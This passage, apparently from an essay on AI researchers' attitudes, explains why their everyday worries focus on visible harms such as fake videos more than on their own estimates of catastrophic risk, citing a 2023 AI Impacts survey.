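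People usually worry about what they can already see and what they might be able to change, though, rather than in proportion to expected deaths. A researcher who works on image generators may reasonably feel more responsible for fake videos than for the end of the world. Many researchers also distrust the public discussion. In 2023, 55% of those AI Impacts surveyed thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Many respondents may also be so unsure of their 5% estimate that it has little effect on what they worry about, which would fit how easily the wording of a question changes their other answers.
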